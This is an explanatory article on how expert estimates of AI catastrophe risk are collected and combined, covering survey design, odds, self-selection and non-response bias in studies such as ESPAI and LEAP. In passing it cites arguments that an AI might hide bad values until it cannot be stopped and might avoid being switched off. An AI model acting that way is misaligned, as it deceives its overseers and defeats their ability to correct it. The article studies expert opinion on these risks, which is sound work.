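# How representative expert views on superintelligence are, and how to combine their probability estimates

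## What expert estimates of superintelligence risk are, and what it means for them to be representative

An expert estimate of superintelligence risk is the probability, as judged by someone who knows the field, that AI far more capable than humans will cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. The list draws on Wikipedia and similar compilations, and "doom" can mean extinction in one estimate and a permanent loss of human power in another. These differences in definition may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

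Turning expert estimates into something a government could use is a small field that grew out of survey research, forecasting and risk analysis. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "representative", which people use to mean two quite different things.

### The event in question

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines it similarly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a slightly stricter definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

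Most surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than directly about superintelligence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), required only that a machine could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. A machine could meet that definition and still fall far short of the newer one, so readers should check the definitions before comparing HLMI surveys.

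A machine that does every task slightly better than a human worker counts as HLMI but not as superintelligence, which must far surpass humans. Müller and Bostrom therefore asked separately how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, or within thirty.

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. In their most direct questions, Grace and colleagues ask about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets the threshold at the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. Humanity could recover from an event of that size, and it could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying, so an event could meet either definition without meeting the other.

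Finally, many of the questions are conditional. Grace and colleagues and Müller and Bostrom both tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then ask how good or bad the long-run result will be. To get from there to the overall chance of a catastrophe caused by HLMI, one multiplies:

$P(\text{catastrophe from HLMI}) = P(\text{HLMI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{HLMI})$

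If an expert thinks HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, then their estimate of the risk from HLMI built this century is 7%. Quoting the 10% without its condition overstates the expert's estimate of that risk.

### A probability with no frequency behind it

When an insurer says that a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year, the estimate comes from counting how many similar houses burned. No such count exists for catastrophe from superintelligence, so an expert's estimate of 10% is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. One way to interpret it is that the expert is as confident that the catastrophe will happen as that a blind draw from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones will produce the red ball. Elicitation is any procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated probability.

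The same belief can also take the form of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$o = \dfrac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \dfrac{o}{1+o}$

| Probability | Odds | Odds as one number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 |

Odds matter here because many of the estimates are near 0% or 100%, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in odds. Moving from 1% to 0.01% cuts the odds by a factor of about 100, while moving from 50% to 51%, a change of about the same number of percentage points, raises them by only 4%. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of at least about ten million in odds. The combined figure can therefore depend heavily on whether one averages percentages or odds.

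### Why anyone asks experts

Expert estimates of superintelligence risk are judgements because nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often things go wrong. Experts can draw analogies with earlier technologies, or with the fate of species that had to share their habitat with humans, but their estimates then depend mostly on which analogy they choose, and that choice is also a judgement.

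Formal models do not avoid the problem either, because somebody still has to decide which model to believe. Grace and colleagues compare several that forecast when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, a question on which there is at least some data. The median dates range from 2052, for a model that uses biological brains as a benchmark, to after 3000, for a model based on the pace of research insights.

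In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that policymakers routinely consult experts when a technology is new and uncertainty is high. The researchers chose their panel with that use in mind. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' familiarity with the field puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. But they add that these are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI.

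Müller and Bostrom knew before their poll that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whatever year the question is asked. This pattern concerns forecasts of timing, not risk, but it is another reason to be cautious about reading a profession's average as a measurement. Baum and colleagues also take the extent of expert disagreement about superintelligence as a sign of how opaque the subject is. Experts on climate change largely agree on its basic parameters, while experts on superintelligence disagree about whether anyone will build it, when, to what design and with what effects.

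The estimates still have some value. A stated probability is evidence of what an informed person believes, but it is evidence about the world only to the extent that the person has good reasons for that belief.

### Resembling the experts and covering the positions

A small invented case shows the two things people mean by "representative". Take a profession of 1,000 AI researchers who hold three positions on superintelligence between them. (A position is a claim about how superintelligence would behave, or how people would control it, together with the argument for the claim. Many people can hold the same one.)

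- Six hundred think that developers will notice a badly behaved system early and switch it off. They put the risk of catastrophe at 1%.
- Three hundred think that developers will usually manage to give such a system good values, but not always. They say 10%.
- One hundred think that a system with bad values would hide them until nobody could stop it. They say 50%.

A pollster invites 100 of these researchers, and all of them answer. The sample perfectly represents the profession, with the three groups in their true proportions of 60, 30 and 10. The average answer is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%, which is also the average for the whole profession.

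Now suppose there is a fourth position that nobody in the profession has worked out: many systems, each harmless alone, do the damage by competing with one another. Suppose too that the argument for it is good, and that anyone who accepted it would put the risk at 30%. Even a poll of all 1,000 researchers would miss this position, because none of them holds it. An outsider who gave it a 20% chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the poll, would estimate the risk at 0.8 × 8.6% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 12.9%, about 1.5 times the poll's figure.

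A group can also include every position without reflecting how many experts hold each one. If a workshop invites one advocate for each of the four positions, the plain average of their answers is about 23%. That number badly misrepresents what the profession thinks, because it gives the hundred pessimists the same weight as the six hundred optimists.

The poll's respondents resemble experts as a group, while the workshop covers the plausible positions. Coverage is the extent to which the views collected include those positions, so it depends on the arguments, whereas resemblance depends on the people.

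Murphy and colleagues call "representative" a contested term in social science and adopt a narrow definition. They draw up a sampling frame (the list from which they invite people) and then reweight the answers so that respondents match the people on the list in observable characteristics. In their account, a survey can be unrepresentative because the list misses part of the population of interest or because the people who answer differ systematically from those who do not. The second problem causes an error called non-response bias.

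Baum and colleagues raise the other worry. In 2017 they built a risk model around the published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but warned that the range of two leading thinkers' views need not match "the breadth of potential plausible thought". They judged it likely that many other plausible positions had yet to be formed, because people had explored the subject so little. Far more people work on it now, but a field doesn't necessarily fill in its gaps as it grows, because newcomers often learn the existing positions.

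An election poll needs no more than a sample that resembles the electorate, because voters' opinions decide the outcome. Expert opinion is only evidence about how superintelligence will behave, and a survey that exactly reproduces a profession's opinions will also reproduce its blind spots. Resemblance still matters, because without it whoever picks the panel can get nearly any average they like, and because the share of experts who accept an argument is some evidence of how well it stands up. But choosing panelists to resemble the profession leaves fewer places for people chosen for their accuracy, and a study that achieves either resemblance or accuracy may still lack the other.

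### Uncertainty within an expert, disagreement between experts

Expert forecasts may vary widely because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are fairly sure of different things.

For a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI in 2030, a standard identity splits the total variance of the forecasts into these two parts:

$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{expert})] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \text{expert}])$

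The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their central forecasts. Suppose one expert expects 10% of hours and another 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average variance within an expert is 25. The two central forecasts each lie 5 points from their mean of 15%, so the variance between the experts is also 25. The total variance is therefore 50, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

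Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split among real experts. Across all the questions that let forecasters express their uncertainty, 49% of the variation lay within forecasters and 51% between them. Experts disagreed sharply on some questions, such as how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. But these questions are about measurable quantities, and the even split may not hold for the risk of catastrophe.

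The distinction is easier to miss with a yes-or-no event, because each expert gives a single number. Two panels of ten people could both average 50%, with all ten people on the first saying 50%, and five on the second saying 0.1% and five saying 99.9%. Reporting only the average would hide this difference. The identity still applies, and since the variance of a yes-or-no event is $p(1-p)$, the total is 0.25 for both panels. All of it is uncertainty on the first panel, while on the second about 0.001 is uncertainty and 0.249 is disagreement.

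Ten people who all estimate the risk at 50% probably lack evidence, and having them discuss it may do little. If the ten instead split evenly into two opposing, confident camps, they must disagree about some premise, and it is worth finding out which one because half of them will turn out to be wrong.

Survey respondents are individually uncertain and also disagree with each other. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and respondents' overall answers ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

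The error band that surveys print around an average shows how precisely the average is estimated, and with enough respondents it can be narrow even when experts disagree widely. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their forecast for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because respondents had moved closer together.

### From conference polls to standing panels

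In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and included a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs. The polls of 2009 to 2013 were small and relied heavily on conferences. Two of them had 21 respondents in 2009 and 35 in 2011, and Müller and Bostrom then surveyed 170 people drawn from two sets of conference participants, a Greek professional association and a list of highly cited authors. In the following decade researchers began to write to everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues, and Grace and colleagues had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A one-off survey cannot show whether a given person has changed their mind. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched what Murphy and colleagues describe as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Its 339 experts receive new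 questions every month, as do members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. In spring 2026 the panel returned for the first time to a question from its opening round, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the May and June 2026 wave, the institute asked the panel directly about a global catastrophe caused by AI.

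### From answers to an estimate

Producing a combined estimate takes several steps, and the early ones limit the later ones because no averaging formula can recover a view that nobody collected. An analyst first chooses whose views to collect and tests whether the people who declined would have changed the result. The analyst then decides how to word the question, in what form experts should state a probability, and whether they should exchange arguments before answering. Once the answers are in, the analyst checks whether they cover the plausible positions before combining them. Combining may mean taking a mean or a median, or averaging odds, and some experts may be given more weight than others. The analyst can also break the catastrophe into the events that would have to occur and combine the experts' views on each, as Baum and colleagues did with the views of Bostrom and Goertzel. The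 last step is to decide how much probability to reserve for positions that nobody put forward.

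## Choosing whose views to collect

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI depend heavily on which group a pollster asks. The table below gives figures for nine groups. Grace and colleagues polled the conference authors. "The summit" is the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). "The tournament" is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The last four rows come from Müller and Bostrom, who published means but no medians for this question.

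| Group | Respondents | Date | Outcome in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI conferences | 2,778 in the whole survey | October 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years | 5% |
| Summit attendees | 59 | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
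| AI specialists in the tournament | Some of its 80 experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 89 | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts | 339 on the panel at launch | May–June 2026 | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 2012 | HLMI's long-run impact is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", assuming HLMI exists | Mean 18% |
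| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 | 2012 | Same | Mean 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2013 | Same | Mean 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2013 | Same | Mean 8% |

Comparing the two tournament rows is fair because both groups answered the same question in the same months. The same is true of Müller and Bostrom's four groups. Most other comparisons in the table are unfair.

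The tournament asked only about extinction, while the question put to the conference authors also included permanent disempowerment, so the 3% and the 5% do not show that one group is more worried than the other. LEAP's 2% assumes slow progress, and its threshold is a death toll, not extinction or disempowerment. Müller and Bostrom's figures assume HLMI and set no deadline. They are also means, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median. Among the 2023 conference authors, the mean was about 14%, nearly three times the median.

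The conference authors and the summit attendees are the closest match between separate studies, but they were asked different questions. The summit's question doesn't mention AI, so it covers extinction from any cause, and it covers a shorter period. Attendees also answered after more than two additional years of rapid AI progress. These differences probably can't account for the fivefold gap between the two groups' estimates. The lowest estimate among the 59 attendees was 5%, which is the conference authors' median.

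A gap between two panels' estimates may come from the outcomes they were asked about rather than from the experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave its catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, again assuming slow progress. These figures don't show that one panel is more than a hundred times as pessimistic as the other, because they measure different outcomes. The 24 risks include false information and the centralisation of power, and the study set its own thresholds of severity, whereas LEAP's catastrophe has to kill hundreds of millions of people.

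### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom's poll is old and small, but it is useful for comparing groups of experts because all four groups were asked the same questions. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. The second had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and its impacts. Müller and Bostrom hosted one of these and organised the other. They reached the third group through the mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI for whom they could find an address. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire but counted in both.

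The groups barely differed on timing, with median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI all falling between 2040 and 2050. But they differed a great deal on danger, with average probabilities of existential catastrophe ranging from 6% to 24%.

The published average for all 170 responses is 18%, but it depends heavily on who answered. The combined mean is about 22% for the two conference groups, which supplied 115 of the responses, and about 7% for the Greek association and the most-cited authors. Weighting all four groups equally would give 14%. The poll's best-known finding, that experts see about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result, also depends on who answered. The conference groups put that chance at 35% and 36%, and the other two at 19% and 21%.

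Müller and Bostrom describe this as a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That label doesn't fit well, because they also report that the vast majority of the people at the Oxford conferences did technical work. The split more likely arises because people who travel to a conference on general AI, or on its philosophy, already find the subject important. They aren't necessarily enthusiasts. Many in the Thessaloniki group were critical of grand claims about AI, but the group's average was still 18%.

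The groups are small, so chance could have a large effect on their averages. With 26 respondents, one person switching from 0% to 100% moves the mean by almost four percentage points. Still, a fourfold difference on an identical question is hard to attribute to chance alone.

### Who counts as an expert

The people who build AI know how developers train systems and how those systems fail. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, gives another reason to listen to them. Nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and AI researchers may be able to use similar regularities in their own field. However, the paper also cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. A regular trend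 helps predict when AI will reach some level of ability, but it is much less useful for judging whether people could control a superintelligence.

Many builders have also never studied the arguments about control. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because the arguments persuade people who hear them, or because unworried people see no reason to read about them.

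Professional interest is a more obvious problem. Builders' careers depend on AI development continuing, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. But the heads of the largest companies have not given low numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews while continuing to build AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the whole debate, argue that the incentive can run the other way, because alarming claims about what AI can do bring influential figures in Silicon Valley attention, political power and investment. If both incentives exist, an analyst can't correct for them by simply raising every builder's estimate.

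Safety researchers know the arguments best, since they wrote most of them. But they are a self-selected group, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it.

The invented profession of 1,000 researchers shows how strong this effect can be. Its mean estimate is 8.6% and its median is 1%. Suppose that safety research attracts 1% of the 600 who put the risk at 1%, 5% of the 300 who put it at 10%, and 20% of the 100 who put it at 50%. The safety field then has 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 members. Their mean estimate is (6 × 1% + 15 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 41 ≈ 28%, and their median is 10%. The field's mean is more than three times the profession's, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

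In general, if $p$ is a person's estimate and $s$ is the probability that someone with that estimate joins the field, then

$\bar{p}_{\text{field}} = \bar{p} + \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)}{\bar{s}}$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages over the whole profession. In the example the covariance is about 0.008 and $\bar{s}$ is 0.041, which adds almost 20 points to the 8.6%.

However, a high average among safety researchers would also appear if studying the problem gave people good reasons to worry. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. That would require asking people for their estimates before they entered the field and again some years later. The summit's organisers warned that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. The people invited to a summit may also over-represent one circle within safety research.

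Economists know how new technologies spread and what slows them down, which helps them estimate how soon AI systems could gain real power over an economy. They have no special insight into whether such systems would obey, and may have to rely on others for that part of the estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, takes its overall risk figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. It calls its own numbers for the separate stages of a catastrophe "rough numerical guesses".

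One reason to include policy specialists is that a catastrophe may depend as much on what governments and companies do as on the technology. A regulator might stop a dangerous project, or a race between two countries might make both careless. However, many of these specialists work for advocacy organisations. LEAP's policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI training, and of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology.

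Superforecasters are the only candidates whom organisers choose for measured accuracy. Most of those on LEAP earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and later work found that their advantage persisted over several years. They also seem to try harder, since in LEAP's first three rounds the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert. But they built their records on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Nobody has a record on human extinction, and it is not clear how far skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to it.

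In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Kauk points out that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts, as well as developers' choices in training them. The narrow range should therefore not be treated as near-agreement among 241 experts.

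Each group is likely to err in different ways, so it is safest to poll several and publish a separate figure for each. Anyone who wants a single number can then see how much it depends on the mix of respondents.

### How LEAP recruited its experts

LEAP partly does this. Murphy and colleagues sought prominent experts, and the 339 at launch were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered. Most earlier surveys had included only people who had published conference papers.

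The researchers built a separate list for each group:

- For computer scientists they took the 200 most-cited authors in AI from a citation database, added 100 highly cited researchers at earlier stages of their careers, and included lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.
- The economists were leading authors on technology, growth and AI, together with members of a standing panel of prominent American economists.
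- For industry they identified core contributors to leading AI models, and randomly chose technical staff at twenty AI companies that had each raised at least $500 million.
- For policy they randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

They also invited the people *TIME* named among the most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024, 12 of whom joined. Invitees could recommend colleagues, which led to another 172 invitations. Recommended colleagues had to meet the criteria of one of the lists or have enough academic citations. The initial lists had 1,773 names, but too few people took part, so the researchers expanded them to about 4,000. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys.

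Outsiders can question these rules because they are explicit, which is an advantage over inviting people without stated criteria. But the rules favour prominence over knowledge of superintelligence. The topics in the citation search included machine learning for mineral prospecting and for earthquake warnings, so a computer scientist could qualify without having thought about how to control an advanced system. Safety researchers have no group of their own, so they have to qualify through one of the other four. Under a broad definition that counted anyone working on AI safety, about 14% of the people on the initial lists had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. The share was twice as high among those who responded. Of the people on the initial lists, 60% live in North America, so the panel may not resemble the experts whom a government in Asia would consult.

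Murphy and colleagues give the four professions equal weight, even though the panel has more policy specialists than economists. Before any other adjustment, one economist's answer counts for about 1.75 times one policy specialist's. Equal weights keep the result from depending on which profession happened to enrol the most people, but nothing about superintelligence makes them correct.

The mix of professions made little difference in LEAP's first three rounds, because the four groups gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. Superforecasters also largely agreed with the experts. Those rounds asked about AI's abilities, adoption and effects on society. The tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters had differed by a factor of about eight on the probability of extinction. The two studies involved different people in different years, but together they suggest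 that experts and forecasters disagree more about how dangerous AI will be than about how fast it will advance. If so, the choice of panelists may affect a panel's estimates of catastrophe even when its members agree about progress.

### Lists of quoted estimates

Many people first encounter expert opinion through lists of "p(doom)" estimates, which collect what public figures have said in interviews, posts and talks. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Wikipedia's article *P(doom)*, the term began among AI researchers and the rationalist community, a loose network interested in reasoning and AI risk. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

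The basic problem with collections of experts' public estimates is that they have no sampling frame, so a reader can't tell how many other experts said nothing, or refused to give a number because they thought the question made no sense.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert statements into three schools of thought and quotes six estimates from Wikipedia's list. The estimates are 50% from both Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, 80% from Dan Hendrycks, over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 0% from Yann LeCun. Their median is 50%, ten times the conference authors' median. The gap is mostly because these six people are well known for their views on the subject.

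The six numbers don't measure the same thing either. Amadori and colleagues present them as estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but note that Amodei's includes intentional misuse. Dates also matter, since Hendrycks's estimate rose from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. LeCun's estimate is 0% in their list, below 0.01% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and below 1% in a social media post cited by *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* These differences matter greatly when averaging odds, and including a 0% makes the result unusable.

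Some compilers help readers interpret the estimates they collect. For example, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book on AI and extinction, warns that definitions, time horizons and conditions vary, and marks the people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI. This information doesn't make up for the absence of people whose views weren't collected.

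Lists also probably favour striking numbers, since low estimates such as 2% rarely make headlines. The closest measurement of such a bias concerns forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who made predictions in public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, though the group called this comparison rough and non-rigorous. One possible cause is that compilers record claims that AI will arrive before some date but ignore claims that it will arrive after it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that biases of this kind shift the median by less than ten years. A compiler of p(doom) figures could make the same mistake by recording everyone who gives a number and leaving out those who say only that they aren't worried.

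The people who compile expert views often have a position to argue too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns of human extinction. It introduces its quotations with a finding from the 2022 survey of AI researchers that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is accurate, but a writer with the opposite aim would have quoted the median answer to the same question, which was 5%.

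A systematic review avoids some of these faults because the reviewers report where they searched and what they excluded. Bareis and colleagues came close to this with the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases on one day in September 2024, using published search terms, and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, then rejected 78 entries after reading the abstracts and another 29 after reading the papers, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two reviewers read each one. They looked for assumptions and arguments, so the review gives no median probability. However, another team could repeat the search and dispute their choices.

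Even so, the search was likely to underrepresent researchers who think the whole idea of existential risk from AI is mistaken. Its terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and a paper qualified only if existential risk was its main subject, and such researchers seldom write papers of that kind. The search also covered only peer-reviewed work, which left out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place.

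Collecting statements directly from researchers avoids both problems. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team coded 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, while only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which many safety researchers would consider the same concern.

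Karanam presents this as a correction to headlines about extinction, and it does show that the people on p(doom) lists are not typical in what they choose to talk about. But it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher may put the risk at 5% and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening, so the 3.4% is compatible with the conference authors' median.

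## Testing whether those who declined would change the result

A survey of well-chosen experts can still mislead if those who decline are less worried about AI than those who answer. Only about one in seven of the researchers who received the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues responded, and the widely quoted 5% median comes from their answers.

### How the 2023 survey recruited

The survey was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led since 2016. Her team began with the roughly 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

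The team first tested payment on two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Payment can also reduce bias, because $50 may attract people who have no particular interest in the future of AI.

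The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on how worried they were. But the emails linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a well-informed researcher might have recognised these and guessed that the survey involved risk.

Survey answers can be very different when people take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted ESPAI question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times ESPAI's median. Self-selection probably explains only part of this gap, since the audience was not a sample of AI researchers, answered more than two years later than ESPAI's respondents and chose from ranges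 instead of giving a number.

ESPAI's response rate was not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but only about 10% would be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. However, a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

Grace ran another round in 2024. In July 2025 she said the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). They had not appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 round is the latest with published results.

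### How much the missing answers could matter

ESPAI asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. What share of all the researchers invited would have done so?

Let $r$ be the response rate and $s$ the share of respondents who hold some view. If nobody who declined holds it, the share among everyone invited is $rs$. If everybody who declined holds it, the share is $rs + (1-r)$. The true share $S$ must lie between the two:

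$rs \;\le\; S \;\le\; rs + (1-r)$

With $r = 0.15$ and $s = 0.38$, and no assumptions about the people who declined, the survey shows only that between 5.7% and 90.7% of the researchers invited would have given at least 10%. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size, about two percentage points either way, assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the people invited.

Neither limit is at all likely, so it helps to consider milder biases. Suppose that researchers who hold the view are $k$ times as likely to respond as those who don't. Then

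$S = \dfrac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$

The table applies this formula to the 38% who gave at least 10%, and separately to the 58% who gave at least 5%.

| How likely concerned researchers are to respond, relative to others | Share of all invited giving at least 10% | Share of all invited giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 58% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 30% | Just under 50% |
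| Twice as likely | 23% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 17% | 32% |

Even if researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up about one in six of those invited. The median is much more sensitive to differences in response rates. Since 58% of respondents gave 5% or more, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if researchers in that group were more than about 1.4 times (0.58 / 0.42) as likely to respond as the rest. With an overall response rate of 15%, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that about 17% of the more concerned researchers responded, compared with 13% of the less concerned.

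### People who stopped partway

Of the people who answered any of the survey's questions, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. These figures don't support some critics' suspicion that unworried researchers began the survey and gave up when they reached the questions about extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote around the time the survey's journal version appeared in October 2025, also calculates the worst case. If the 5% who dropped out were exactly the least concerned people, the true median would be the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5% of unconcerned people had skipped the question, the median would be the 45th percentile. The recorded answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

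This calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of everyone who opened it. AI Impacts thinks any bias from them is small, because they could see only the first three pages and only the third mentioned human extinction. They probably left for many different reasons, but if all of them would have given less than 5% on the HLMI question, including them would reduce the share of people who gave 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. Another 15,000 or so people never opened the survey.

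### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to compare the two groups by gender, region, PhD start year, number of citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

Some groups were clearly under-represented. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate (the rate for everyone invited). AI Impacts puts this figure at 84% for people who studied as undergraduates in Asia and about 66% for women. The figure for women should be about 70%, because the 66% in the paper is how common women were among respondents relative to non-respondents. The largest gap was for people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

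These gaps can't have changed the result much. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited and perhaps 7% of those who answered. If women's average estimate were five percentage points below men's, weighting their answers to match their share of those invited would lower the overall average by only about 0.15 points. Correcting for the shortage of respondents with Asian degrees would raise the average, since people who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

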